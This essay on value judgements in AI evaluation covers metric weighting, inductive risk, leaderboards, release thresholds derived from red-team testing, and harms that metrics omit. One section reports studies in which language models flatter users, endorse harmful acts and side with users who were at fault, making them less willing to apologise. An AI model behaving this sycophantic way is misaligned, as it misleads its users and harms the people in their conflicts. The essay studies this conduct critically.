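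Suppose a charity runs an online advice service for people in debt. In a test set of 10,000 messages, 200 come from people in distress who need an urgent reply. The charity wants software to flag these messages so that a trained volunteer can read them first. It compares two systems and a dummy that never flags anything.

| | System A | System B | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in distress found | 160 | 100 | 0 |
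| People in distress missed | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 160 | 25 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.75% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0 |

B has higher accuracy than A. A's accuracy is no higher than the dummy's, because 9,800 of the messages need no flag and the dummy gets them all right. The dummy does poorly on F1, but A and B get the same F1 score because A's precision equals B's recall and vice versa.

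To choose between them, the charity has to say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as w false alarms, the total cost of each system's errors is:

- System A: 40w + 160
- System B: 100w + 25

A is better when 40w + 160 is less than 100w + 25, that is, when w is above 2.25. With A, the charity would find 60 more people than with B but would also get 135 more false alarms, or 2.25 for each extra person found.

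By the same calculation, neither system is worth using if w is below 0.25 or above 241. Below 0.25, the dummy is best. Above 241, volunteers should treat every message as urgent, because A's 40 misses would outweigh the 9,640 false alarms this would add to A's 160. Accuracy sets w at 1, so anyone who picks B for its accuracy is relying on a value that few people would defend for this purpose.

The right value of w depends on what happens after a flag. If a volunteer reads the message and sends a kind reply, a false alarm takes a few minutes, and w could reasonably be in the hundreds. If the charity calls the police, a false alarm may bring officers to the door of someone who was being sarcastic, and w should be much lower. A software company that sells the same system to both kinds of charity cannot pick one value of w that suits both. The two errors also affect different people. Misses hurt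 people in distress, while false alarms take up volunteers' time or intrude on people who were fine.

F1 also contains a weight, though it is harder to see. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that F1 stays the same if the numbers of false positives and false negatives are swapped. That holds when the number of true positives is fixed, but on a given test set every extra miss also removes a true positive, so a miss lowers F1 more than a false alarm does. At an F1 score of F, a miss counts as much as (2 − F)/F false alarms. This is 2.25 at 0.615, which is why A and B tie, but about 5.7 at 0.3 and only about 1.2 at 0.9. The weight on a missed person therefore shrinks as systems improve, although the harm to that person stays the same. It is hard to think of a reason to choose such a weighting deliberately.

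A variant called F-beta lets the evaluator favour recall. With beta set to 2, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.54, but someone still has to choose beta. Another common metric, the area under the curve (AUC), averages performance over every threshold at which a system could raise an alarm. The charity will use only one threshold, so Hutchinson and colleagues consider it more useful to report precision and recall at several specific thresholds.

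### What the average hides

Suppose the charity decides that a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. A's weighted error total is then 560 and B's is 1,025, so the charity prefers A. Before buying, it checks who A misses. Of the 200 people in distress, 20 write in a minority dialect, and they account for 16 of A's 40 misses.

| | People in distress | Found by A | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in the minority dialect | 20 | 4 | 20% |
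| Everyone else | 180 | 156 | 87% |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 80% |

A is six times as likely to miss a person in distress who writes in the dialect. Its measured recall for this group is 20%, but the test included only 20 such people, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance.

The overall figure also gives the developer little reason to fix the problem. If A found none of the 20, its recall would fall by just two points, to 78%. The developer could make up those two points by finding four more people in the majority, which is probably easier because the training data contain more messages like theirs.

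Suppose B misses half of the people in each group. A would then find 66 more people in the majority than B, but 6 fewer who write in the dialect. Choosing a value of w doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, because w compares kinds of error, regardless of who suffers them. Someone who wants to help as many people as possible will choose A, while someone who gives priority to the worst-served group will choose B, whose recall for that group is 50%. Hutchinson and colleagues mention the second rule, known as maximin, as one that evaluators could borrow from research on fair division. The charity might do better to choose neither and ask the developer to improve A, but it would not know to ask without the disaggregated results.

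Disaggregation works only for groups that are in the test. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) cites an analysis of 130 AI medical devices approved in the United States, 93 of which were not assessed at more than one site. If a hospital's patients include groups missing from the test site, dividing the results more finely cannot show how the device performs for them.

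Gupta and colleagues also apply the point to testing itself, which can hurt people. They suggest that a team choose the evaluation with the highest expected value, meaning the information it yields minus a weighted sum of ethical harms and minus the cost. They acknowledge that two test procedures can have the same expected harm but harm very different people. The team must also judge how to weight the harms. If it tests distress software on live messages, for instance, it has to decide how much privacy to give up for a more realistic test.

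A fairness metric summarises gaps between people as a score, but that score can mislead. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) draw on their own studies of the more than 30 fairness metrics researchers have used for recommender systems, the software that suggests things like jobs or films. Some of these metrics cannot reach the ends of their own scale. On a scale from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (perfectly unfair), a score of 0.5 looks middling, but it is poor if the metric can only produce scores between 0.3 and 0.6. Other metrics stay close to 0 however unfair the system is. Rampisela and colleagues also found that metrics of fairness between groups cannot replace metrics of fairness between individuals. For the charity, the small table above is more informative than any of these scores would be.

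### Six assumptions behind an accuracy score

The distress example involves two of the six assumptions, described earlier, that Hutchinson and colleagues find in common practice. They present the six as a chain in which the evaluator begins by wanting to understand how a model will affect the people and systems around it, and each assumption narrows that question until only accuracy on a test set remains.

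| Assumption | What the evaluator still has to find out | A question the charity would neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | How useful the model is where people use it | Did the people whose messages trained the model consent? |
| Abstraction from context | How useful its outputs are, given the inputs and the right answers | Do volunteers stop reading messages without a flag? |
| Ignoring inputs | How useful its outputs are, given only the right answers | Whose messages does it miss? |
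| Quantifiability | The average of one numerical score per message | Can a single scale cover both a missed plea for help and an unwanted police visit? |
| Equivalent failures | The probability that an output is right | Is a miss worse than a false alarm? |
| Valid test data | The share of right outputs on the test set | Will next year's messages resemble these? |

The charity rejects the assumption that failures are equivalent when it chooses a value for w, and it stops ignoring the inputs when it looks at dialects. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that some fairness evaluations drop these two assumptions but keep the other four. In particular, a formula that includes w still requires harms to fit on a single scale, which is disputed.

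"Consequentialism" is a slightly unfair name for the first assumption. In moral philosophy, it means that only consequences determine whether an action is right. A consistent consequentialist would count the distress of an underpaid data worker or the energy used in training, since those are consequences of building the model. Common practice makes a narrower assumption, that only the direct effects of using the finished model matter. Hutchinson and colleagues make this point when they describe how the assumption works. Their criticism should therefore appeal to consequentialists as well as to people who think consent matters for its own sake.

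A survey of 200 papers is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the spread of chatbots. Of the 97 papers on language technology that evaluated a model, 47 reported accuracy, 45 an F-score and 43 a metric related to precision. Only 25 reported one related to recall, so most gave no separate figure for what the model missed. Papers in the whole sample rarely broke down their results, and none analysed fairness. Most gave neither examples of the model's behaviour nor an analysis of its errors.

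Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks is the most comparable newer survey. In each survey, about 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. The two surveys cover different kinds of paper and count slightly different things, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they show no sign of progress. It remains unclear how often current evaluations weight errors by the severity of their consequences.

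### The argument from inductive risk

A defender of neutral measurement could accept all of this and reply that choosing a metric comes before the science. Once someone has chosen, the evaluator simply measures. Philosophers had this dispute long before AI benchmarks existed. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), thought it too easy to argue that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study. An opponent can say that this choice happens outside science. He wanted to show that values enter scientific reasoning itself, and his argument has four premises:

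1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

Scientists make value judgements as part of their job. Rudner compares two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence for the hypothesis about the drug. Choosing a level of statistical significance is also a value judgement. A researcher who uses the common 5% level accepts a 1-in-20 risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that "there is nothing sacred" about such levels.

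The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that scientists run this risk throughout a study, not only at the end. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

When researchers set the significance level for a study of whether dioxins cause cancer, they trade false positives, which lead to needlessly strict regulation, against false negatives, which leave the public exposed. They could reduce both by using more animals, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. When they interpret the results, they have to decide whether there is a dose below which dioxins cause no cancer. A study with 50 rats per dose cannot detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate, so the data do not settle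 whether such a dose exists. Countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not.

Between these two steps, someone has to decide what the data are. In a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave female rats dioxin for two years, and pathologists then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Other experts re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 evaluation used a new classification meant to make the slides easier to judge, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who treats them all as cancer. Since the slides alone cannot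 settle these cases, Douglas argues that the pathologist should consider which mistake would be worse.

Critics sometimes overlook the limits Douglas sets on the argument. Values help determine how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence, so wanting a result to be true is no reason to believe it. Values also have no role when the chance of error is negligible or when an error would have no practical effects, as in some basic physics.

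### Could evaluators just report the numbers?

Richard Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He held that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, only say how probable they are. Suppose tests suggest a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to monkeys kept as pets. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe would not suit both uses. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide according to what is at stake.

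This is excellent advice for metrics. An evaluator who follows it would publish how many people A and B each found and missed and how many false alarms each raised, and let each buyer choose w. The charity that sends kind replies and the charity that calls the police could then use the same results to buy different systems. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately when the harms are too different to compare.

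Rudner had anticipated the objection and replied that to say a hypothesis is 90% probable is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that second hypothesis either, but he considered the reply one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his view does not look much like science as people know it, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability.

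Douglas's reply is more damaging for AI evaluation. Before a scientist can report a probability, someone has to classify the borderline slides. Similarly, someone had to decide which of the 10,000 messages came from people in distress. "I can't do this any more" could refer to a person's life or to a tax form. Suppose 40 of A's 160 false alarms are ambiguous in this way, B flagged only 5 of those 40, and a more cautious team would have labelled all 40 as distress.

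| | A, original labels | B, original labels | A, cautious labels | B, cautious labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 160 | 100 | 200 | 105 |
| Missed | 40 | 100 | 40 | 135 |
| False alarms | 160 | 25 | 120 | 20 |
| F1 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.714 | 0.575 |

Each system's outputs are the same in both cases, but A now clearly wins instead of tying. A buyer who receives only the original counts cannot undo the labelling decision by choosing a different w.

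To extend Jeffrey's approach to this case, the evaluator could mark the 40 messages as borderline and publish the results under both sets of labels. But every evaluation involves many such decisions, and nobody can report the results of every combination. The evaluator therefore has to judge which decisions matter enough to report, presumably by how much harm a wrong choice could do.

Another reply concerns the people who receive the results. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), argues that scientific advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. The philosopher Gregor Betz has cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in defence of value-free science. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the panel has to translate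 its findings for its audience. Much the same is true of a benchmark report, since an evaluator who has to give a minister a red, amber or green rating must decide which results count as amber.

The argument still has serious critics. Isaac Levi, another early opponent, pointed out that scientists adopt their profession's standards of evidence when they join it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains that an individual scientist applying the 5% rule would then have no value judgement to make, although the community may have made one in setting the rule. Henschen contends in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have refuted neither Levi nor Jeffrey. Hatchwell offers a new defence of Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

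Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, attack the argument more broadly. They note that a significance test only helps scientists decide whether an effect appears in the data. To accept a scientific claim, scientists also need other kinds of evidence that rule out the alternatives. They grant that scientists can always be wrong, but deny that social values are a good way to manage that risk. Scientists who disagree about evidence can hope to converge because they share an interest in the truth, but there may be no common standard for settling disputes about social values.

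These criticisms are strongest for basic research, such as testing whether a new learning method works, where a claim has no particular use and others can correct it later. The charity, however, has to buy a system or go without one, and waiting for scientists to agree has drawbacks of its own. Levi's point applies quite directly to benchmarks. A researcher who reports F1 because everyone in the field does may not have made a value judgement, but the convention still sets a weight on misses, probably one that nobody chose. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about learning algorithms. He finds that some arguments that they must contain social values are too hasty, but that putting even purely scientific aims into practice inevitably introduces such values.

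### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks systems by benchmark score. Its readers, like the doctor and the vet, have different purposes, so a single ranking will be wrong for some readers whenever systems make different kinds of error. A ranks first if w is above 2.25, and B ranks first if w is between 0.25 and 2.25.

A ranking does not always depend on w. If a third system missed 30 people and raised 20 false alarms, it would beat both A and B at any positive value of w. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that careful comparison may yield only a partial ordering, in which some systems clearly beat others and some pairs have no overall winner. A leaderboard could show this by publishing the counts and letting readers set w. Developers would find it harder to advertise than a single ranking, but readers would learn which differences matter for their purpose.

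Most benchmarks weight every test item equally, so common kinds of item dominate the score. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests, argues that values enter through the choice and weighting of tasks, the standards of validity for benchmarks, and feedback. The feedback arises because people design models and even hardware to do well on a popular benchmark, which makes it harder to replace. An error in the weights can therefore matter more on a leaderboard than in a single purchase.

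Leaderboard scores can still be honest, and some choices of weights are better than others. For example, setting w to 1 is a poor choice for a charity that sends kind replies, and the charity can explain why.

### Rubrics

Graders who use a rubric are in much the same position as the pathologists. Suppose the charity also wants a chatbot to answer routine questions, and a grader has to decide whether each answer "advises the user to seek help when appropriate". Some answers will mention help vaguely or near the end. The chatbot will look safer if the grader passes these answers than if the grader fails them.

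Douglas's example suggests that evaluators should decide in advance how graders treat borderline answers. "If in doubt, fail" makes sense for advice about suicide, where a false pass is dangerous, but for spelling it would only waste the developer's time. Graders can also mark answers as borderline, so that the evaluator can report the score with and without them. If graders decide by majority vote, the vote count is also informative, as it was with the seven pathologists, because an answer that passes by four votes to three is not as safe as one that passes unanimously.

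Hiding which system wrote an answer prevents graders from favouring one on purpose. If borderline answers are equally common in both systems, it also ensures that a strict or lenient grader affects both about equally. But graders may recognise a chatbot by its style, just as the pathologists could recognise rats that had received high doses by other damage to their livers. Most of the borderline growths were also in those rats. Similarly, if one chatbot hedges more than the other, most of the borderline answers will be its own, so the rule for borderline cases will largely determine which chatbot wins.

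Using a language model as a grader also involves a value judgement. If the model tends to pass doubtful answers, the evaluation accepts more false passes in exchange for fewer false fails. That is a policy on inductive risk, even if nobody chose it. Evaluators should count false passes and false fails separately, because the model's overall rate of agreement with people doesn't show which way it leans.

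### Release thresholds

The argument is least controversial when applied to the decision whether to release a model, because release is an action and Jeffrey agreed that rational action depends on the stakes as well as on probabilities. The open questions are what the threshold should be and who should set it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model do something harmful. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may not have tried enough times. The derivation runs as follows:

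- L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one for no reason.
- The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe, after testing, are no higher than 1/L.
- The odds after testing equal the odds before testing, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the test results if the model is unsafe, divided by their probability if it is safe.
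- The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than τ = 1/(L × O₀).

A regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and start with even odds that the model is unsafe. Then τ is 1/100, so release requires results that are at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The number of clean test runs needed depends on how rarely an unsafe model would misbehave. Under the paper's assumptions, it is 915 runs for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, 915 runs is comfortably within reach of current practice and 92,097 is out of reach.

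The value judgement, L, affects the number of test runs much less than the rarity of the harm does. If runs are independent, each clean run multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of L. Setting L at 1,000 instead of 100 requires only about 50% more runs, while ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many. People who disagree strongly about values may therefore ask for fairly similar tests, provided they agree on how rare a harm they need to rule out. But L can still determine whether a model is approved. After 915 clean runs, a regulator who set L at 100 would approve the model, and one who set it at 1,000 would not.

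Developers and the public are likely to prefer different values of L. A delay costs the developer revenue, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. A delay can also harm the public, for instance if the model would have helped doctors, so the public's preferred L is finite.

A choice that looks like a statistical detail may contain a value judgement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses thresholds for uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. It says that developers may compare the threshold with either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose the limit is 5% and the estimated uplift is 3%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 7%. The model passes if the developer uses the average but fails if the developer uses the upper end. A developer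 who chooses the average gives relatively high weight to avoiding needless delay, and should say so before seeing the results.

Published safety policies do not always make these choices clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with describing in unusual detail what it considers before a release, including how much its safeguards reduce the risk and how likely misuse is, but found no quantified confidence level or safety margin in the company's framework. Without them, an outsider who objects to a release cannot tell whether they disagree with the company about the evidence or about how much risk is acceptable.

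## Harms that metrics leave out

A release threshold can only account for harms included in the calculation, and many are left out. To find these, an evaluator needs a definition of harm that does not depend on the system making a mistake.

### Harm, error, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's interests or rights. The table compares harm with four related ideas, with the company that sorts its customers' complaints as the example.

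| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An output that differs from the right answer | The software flags a calm message as angry |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | False alarms are much more common for second-language writers |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | A flagged customer has a 1-in-500 chance of wrongly losing her account |
| Harm | A setback to someone's interests or rights | A customer loses her account and the credit in it |
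| Wrong without a loss | A breach of what someone is owed that leaves nobody worse off | The company trains software on a customer's messages after promising not to, and nothing in her life changes |

The concept of a hazard comes from safety engineering. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, explain that a hazard exists when some property of a system moves outside its expected range in a way that could lead to harm. (Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks is a different study with the same main title.) Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, discuss how the European Union's main law on AI defines risk.

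Many errors do no harm. If the software wrongly flags a calm message, the customer may simply get an earlier reply. Harm can also occur without any error, and without the person noticing. Rismani and colleagues adopt a definition of harm as "adverse lived experiences", which seems too narrow because people can lose an opportunity without experiencing anything, as when software never shows them a job advert.

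If a company trains a model on a customer's messages after promising not to, and she loses nothing as a result, it is a borderline case of harm. The company has harmed her if harm includes setbacks to her rights, such as the right to decide how it uses her messages, but has only wronged her if harm is limited to setbacks to her interests. A survey of customers' finances and health would not detect the problem, but comparing the company's promises with its training data would.

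### Five reasons for an omission

| Why the evaluation omits the harm | A documented case |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked about it | Tests of flattery checked whether models agreed with false claims, but not whether they approved of bad behaviour |
| It falls on people outside the test | Users rate a chatbot's advice about a quarrel, but the other person in the quarrel does not |
| It builds up slowly or across many systems | Contact with other people feels more effortful to users of flattering AI over time |
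| It depends on what an act means to the person affected | Researchers use scripture as training and test data |
| It comes from the system working correctly | A university accurately predicts which discounts will attract richer students, and gives less aid to poorer ones |

The remedy depends on why a metric misses a harm. A new test may be enough if nobody tested for the harm, but when the harm comes from the system working correctly, improving the score can make the harm worse.

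### Answers that flatter the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it. Early tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a factual claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) points out that these tests miss cases where a model approves of the user's conduct. A model can contradict and flatter a user in the same sentence. For instance, if someone admits to doing wrong, it might tell them they did what was right for them.

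To test for this, the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. In every case, the forum had decided that the writer was at fault. On average, 11 language models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took an explicit position. The median model took an explicit position only 1,432 times, so endorsements made up a smaller share of all answers. A test of factual questions, such as the capital of France, could not have found these results. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may flatter less.

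Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set it up to be either flattering or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among the other participants, who read a single answer about an imagined conflict.

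The other person in the quarrel took no part in these conversations. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the flattering answers were also less likely to mention that person or consider their perspective. An evaluator who collects ratings only from users therefore doesn't hear from the other person, who may never get an apology.

The study is limited because it measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. It is also impossible to say who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had judged the original writers to be in the wrong, but participants had no relationship to lose in them.

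In both of the preprint's experiments, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

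This preference has limits. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings used to study or train chatbots. People preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about flattery in about 9% of the online discussions it analysed, while other users described ChatGPT's validation as therapeutic. Training a chatbot on user ratings will therefore not always teach it to flatter. But ratings are a poor way to detect flattery when it does occur, because many users like the answers that make them less willing to apologise.

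### Harms that accumulate

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* describes a change that evaluators can't observe by grading one conversation. They would have to follow the same people for weeks and ask about their friendships as well as the chatbot.

Gasiola and colleagues explain how the choice of event over which risk is measured can make an accumulating harm look negligible. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 seriously worsens a user's judgement. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 3,650 a year, so if the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is about 31%. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to report the risk per conversation rather than the risk per year.

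Harms can also accumulate across systems. Suppose five employers use different software to screen the same applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the errors are independent, all five employers will reject only one good candidate in 100,000. If they all buy the same program and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, they will all reject one in ten. Each employer's test shows a 10% error rate in both cases, so no employer can tell from its test how many good candidates all five rejected.

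### Religious texts as data

The Bible is convenient for research on language technology because it has been carefully translated into more than 2,000 languages, is often free to use, and has numbered verses that make it easy to match sentences across languages. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) found that thousands of papers in the field's main archive appear to use religious texts. In a sample examined more closely, 48% of the 88 papers that mentioned the Bible concerned at least one Indigenous language. Of the 64 that mentioned the Koran, 73% were about machine translation, and they typically used verses to test a system.

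A translation metric can show whether such a system reproduces a verse accurately, but not whether believers object to the verse being used as test data or to a machine translating it at all. Hutchinson notes that translating the Quran is controversial among Muslims, yet none of the translation papers he surveyed discussed the ethics of doing so. For some Indigenous communities, a Bible translation may also recall the missionaries who tried to replace their religion. These possible harms to dignity, which Hutchinson calls "dignitive harms", depend on a text's history and on what it means to the people who hold it sacred or once had it imposed on them.

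When someone finally asks permission to use the text in a dataset, the copyright holder may refuse, as happened with JW300. Released in 2019, the dataset contains about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages, taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Researchers had cited it more than 180 times by March 2024. Masakhane, a grassroots African project, used it to train translation models until lawyers advised in 2023 that this infringed copyright. Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused. The refusal might surprise an outsider, since the group distributes its magazines around the world.

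The refusal is good evidence that the owner did not consent, but weak evidence that anyone's dignity was injured, because it came from an organisation with a copyright and the dispute was legal. Hutchinson argues that researchers risk offending religious communities, but he presents no testimony from believers and acknowledges that he lacks first-hand experience of religion. He also mentions Indigenous communities that have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, so the same dataset could offend one community and help another.

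Hutchinson suggests applying more than one ethical theory to the problem. Someone who judges actions by their consequences will ask who suffers and who gains from better translation, while someone who thinks in terms of duties will ask whether the right people helped make the dataset and whether the community consented. On the second view, researchers could wrong a community that never learns of the dataset and loses nothing by it. Tests of the finished system could not detect this wrong, because it occurred before anyone built the system.

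### An emotion recogniser that is never wrong

A thought experiment is the easiest way to isolate harms that come from a system working correctly. In this one, an employer installs software that reads its employees' faces, voices and emails and reports what each person feels. Mohammad holds that no machine could do this reliably, but the imagined software is never wrong about anyone, whatever their dialect or way of showing emotion. Its accuracy would remove many common objections, but not all of them.

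| Objection | When the software is never wrong |
|---|---|
| It mistakes tiredness for hostility | Disappears |
| It misreads some groups more often than others | Disappears |
| Employees did not choose to reveal their feelings | Remains |
| It can identify teams that are ready to strike without naming anyone | Gets stronger |
| An employee in a disciplinary hearing cannot keep her feelings to herself | Gets stronger |
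| A manager can use an employee's fear of dismissal to hold down her pay | Gets stronger |

The objections that remain closely follow the privacy section of Mohammad's ethics sheet. He quotes the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian, who says that privacy is about choice rather than secrecy. An employee may be willing to tell her manager that she is miserable but still object to software that tells him before she does. With that section's other concerns, such as mass surveillance and self-incrimination, a more accurate system gives the person watching more power.

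A correct reading can also lead to a bad decision. The software might correctly report that an employee is angry every morning, and her manager might conclude that she dislikes her job when she is angry about a divorce. She would have no grounds to contest the reading, but she would need a way to contest how her manager used it. Accuracy tests are therefore not enough to address consideration 39 of the ethics sheet, which covers harms from systems that work as designed.

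Software that infers employees' emotions would take away some of their privacy even if it were never wrong. A manager sees only some of what people feel and forgets much of it, and employees can compose themselves before a meeting. The software would remove that protection and could keep a record for years. A defender of the software could fairly reply that perceptive managers already read people's moods and nobody wants to ban them, but that only counts against the view that inferring emotions is always wrong.

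The defender could also point to benefits, such as finding people close to burnout, but much of this benefit is available without giving the employer the results. Most of the remaining objections would no longer be convincing if the software reported only to the employee and she could switch it off. So they are more about who controls the information and what they can do with it than about the recognition itself. Consent alone would not resolve them, because an employee who needs her job may not feel free to refuse.

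The thought experiment shows that accuracy alone does not make such software acceptable, but it cannot establish how serious the remaining harms are in a real office, where the software would also make many mistakes.

### The EU rule on emotion recognition

The EU AI Act already prohibits most uses of this kind. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, employers may not use such systems to judge whether staff are enthusiastic enough, and schools may not use them to check whether pupils are bored. Systems that fall under an exception still count as high-risk and must meet requirements such as risk management. Those requirements take effect separately from the ban, and in August 2026 Gasiola and colleagues still described the Act as not fully applicable.

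The ban sets no accuracy threshold, so it would apply even to a recogniser that was never wrong. The Act's preamble gives unreliability and possible discrimination as reasons for the ban, and a perfectly accurate system would remove both. But the preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, which accuracy would not change.

Gasiola and colleagues interpret the exceptions as weighing harms against purposes. In their view, emotion recognition interferes with employees' rights just as much when an employer uses it for safety, but protecting someone's life or health can justify the interference. This fits the thought experiment quite well, since a system's purpose and who controls it can matter more than its error rate.

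The rule has a large gap, though. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that infers emotions only from the words of an email. An employer could use such software to find discontented teams, and every objection that holds even for a perfectly accurate system would still apply. The ban also protects only employees and students, so it would not stop the company in the complaints example from sorting angry messages from customers.

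### What 791 ethics measures cover

The EU rule deals with one omitted harm by prohibiting a practice, but researchers more often respond to a neglected harm by proposing a new measure. In a study published in October 2025, Rismani and colleagues examined what such measures cover. They searched two large databases for papers from 2017 to August 2023, followed citations, and took suggestions from three experts. They kept 257 papers that proposed ways to measure whether an AI system respects ethical principles, and found 791 measures in them.

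For each measure, the researchers recorded which part of the system it examined, which property it measured, which hazard it could reveal and which type of harm might follow. For example, a bank might compare how often its software approves loans for men and women. Here the part is the software's output, and the property is how approvals are distributed. The hazard would be that the software approves women less often, and the harm would be that women lose access to credit.

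Four principles accounted for about 90% of the measures: fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) and trust (11%). Seven others, including dignity, autonomy and sustainability, made up the rest. Of all the measures, 57% assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, but only 25% assessed how people interact with the output and 16% assessed the data. These shares overlap because some measures covered more than one part of a system. Very few covered the whole system.

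| Type of harm | What it means | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, including loss of privacy or control | 231 (29%) |
| Social system | Large-scale effects on society | 205 (26%) |
| Allocative | Loss of money or opportunities | 198 (25%) |
| Representational | Reinforcing the lower status of a social group | 104 (13%) |
| Quality of service | The system works worse for some groups | 53 (7%) |

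Some types of harm have no measures, although the totals for the broad categories look fairly balanced. Of the 205 measures of harm to social systems, 139 are measures of transparency, such as whether people understand an explanation. Others cover energy use and emissions, but none covers cultural, economic or political harm. Similarly, 107 of the 231 measures of interpersonal harm are about privacy, and none covers violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking.

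Rismani and colleagues identify five wider gaps:

- Most measures examine one component at a time, although harm often results from how components and people interact. A good model can still be unsafe if its users trust it too much.
- The measurements take place far from the people who may suffer the harm. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced.
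- Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate.
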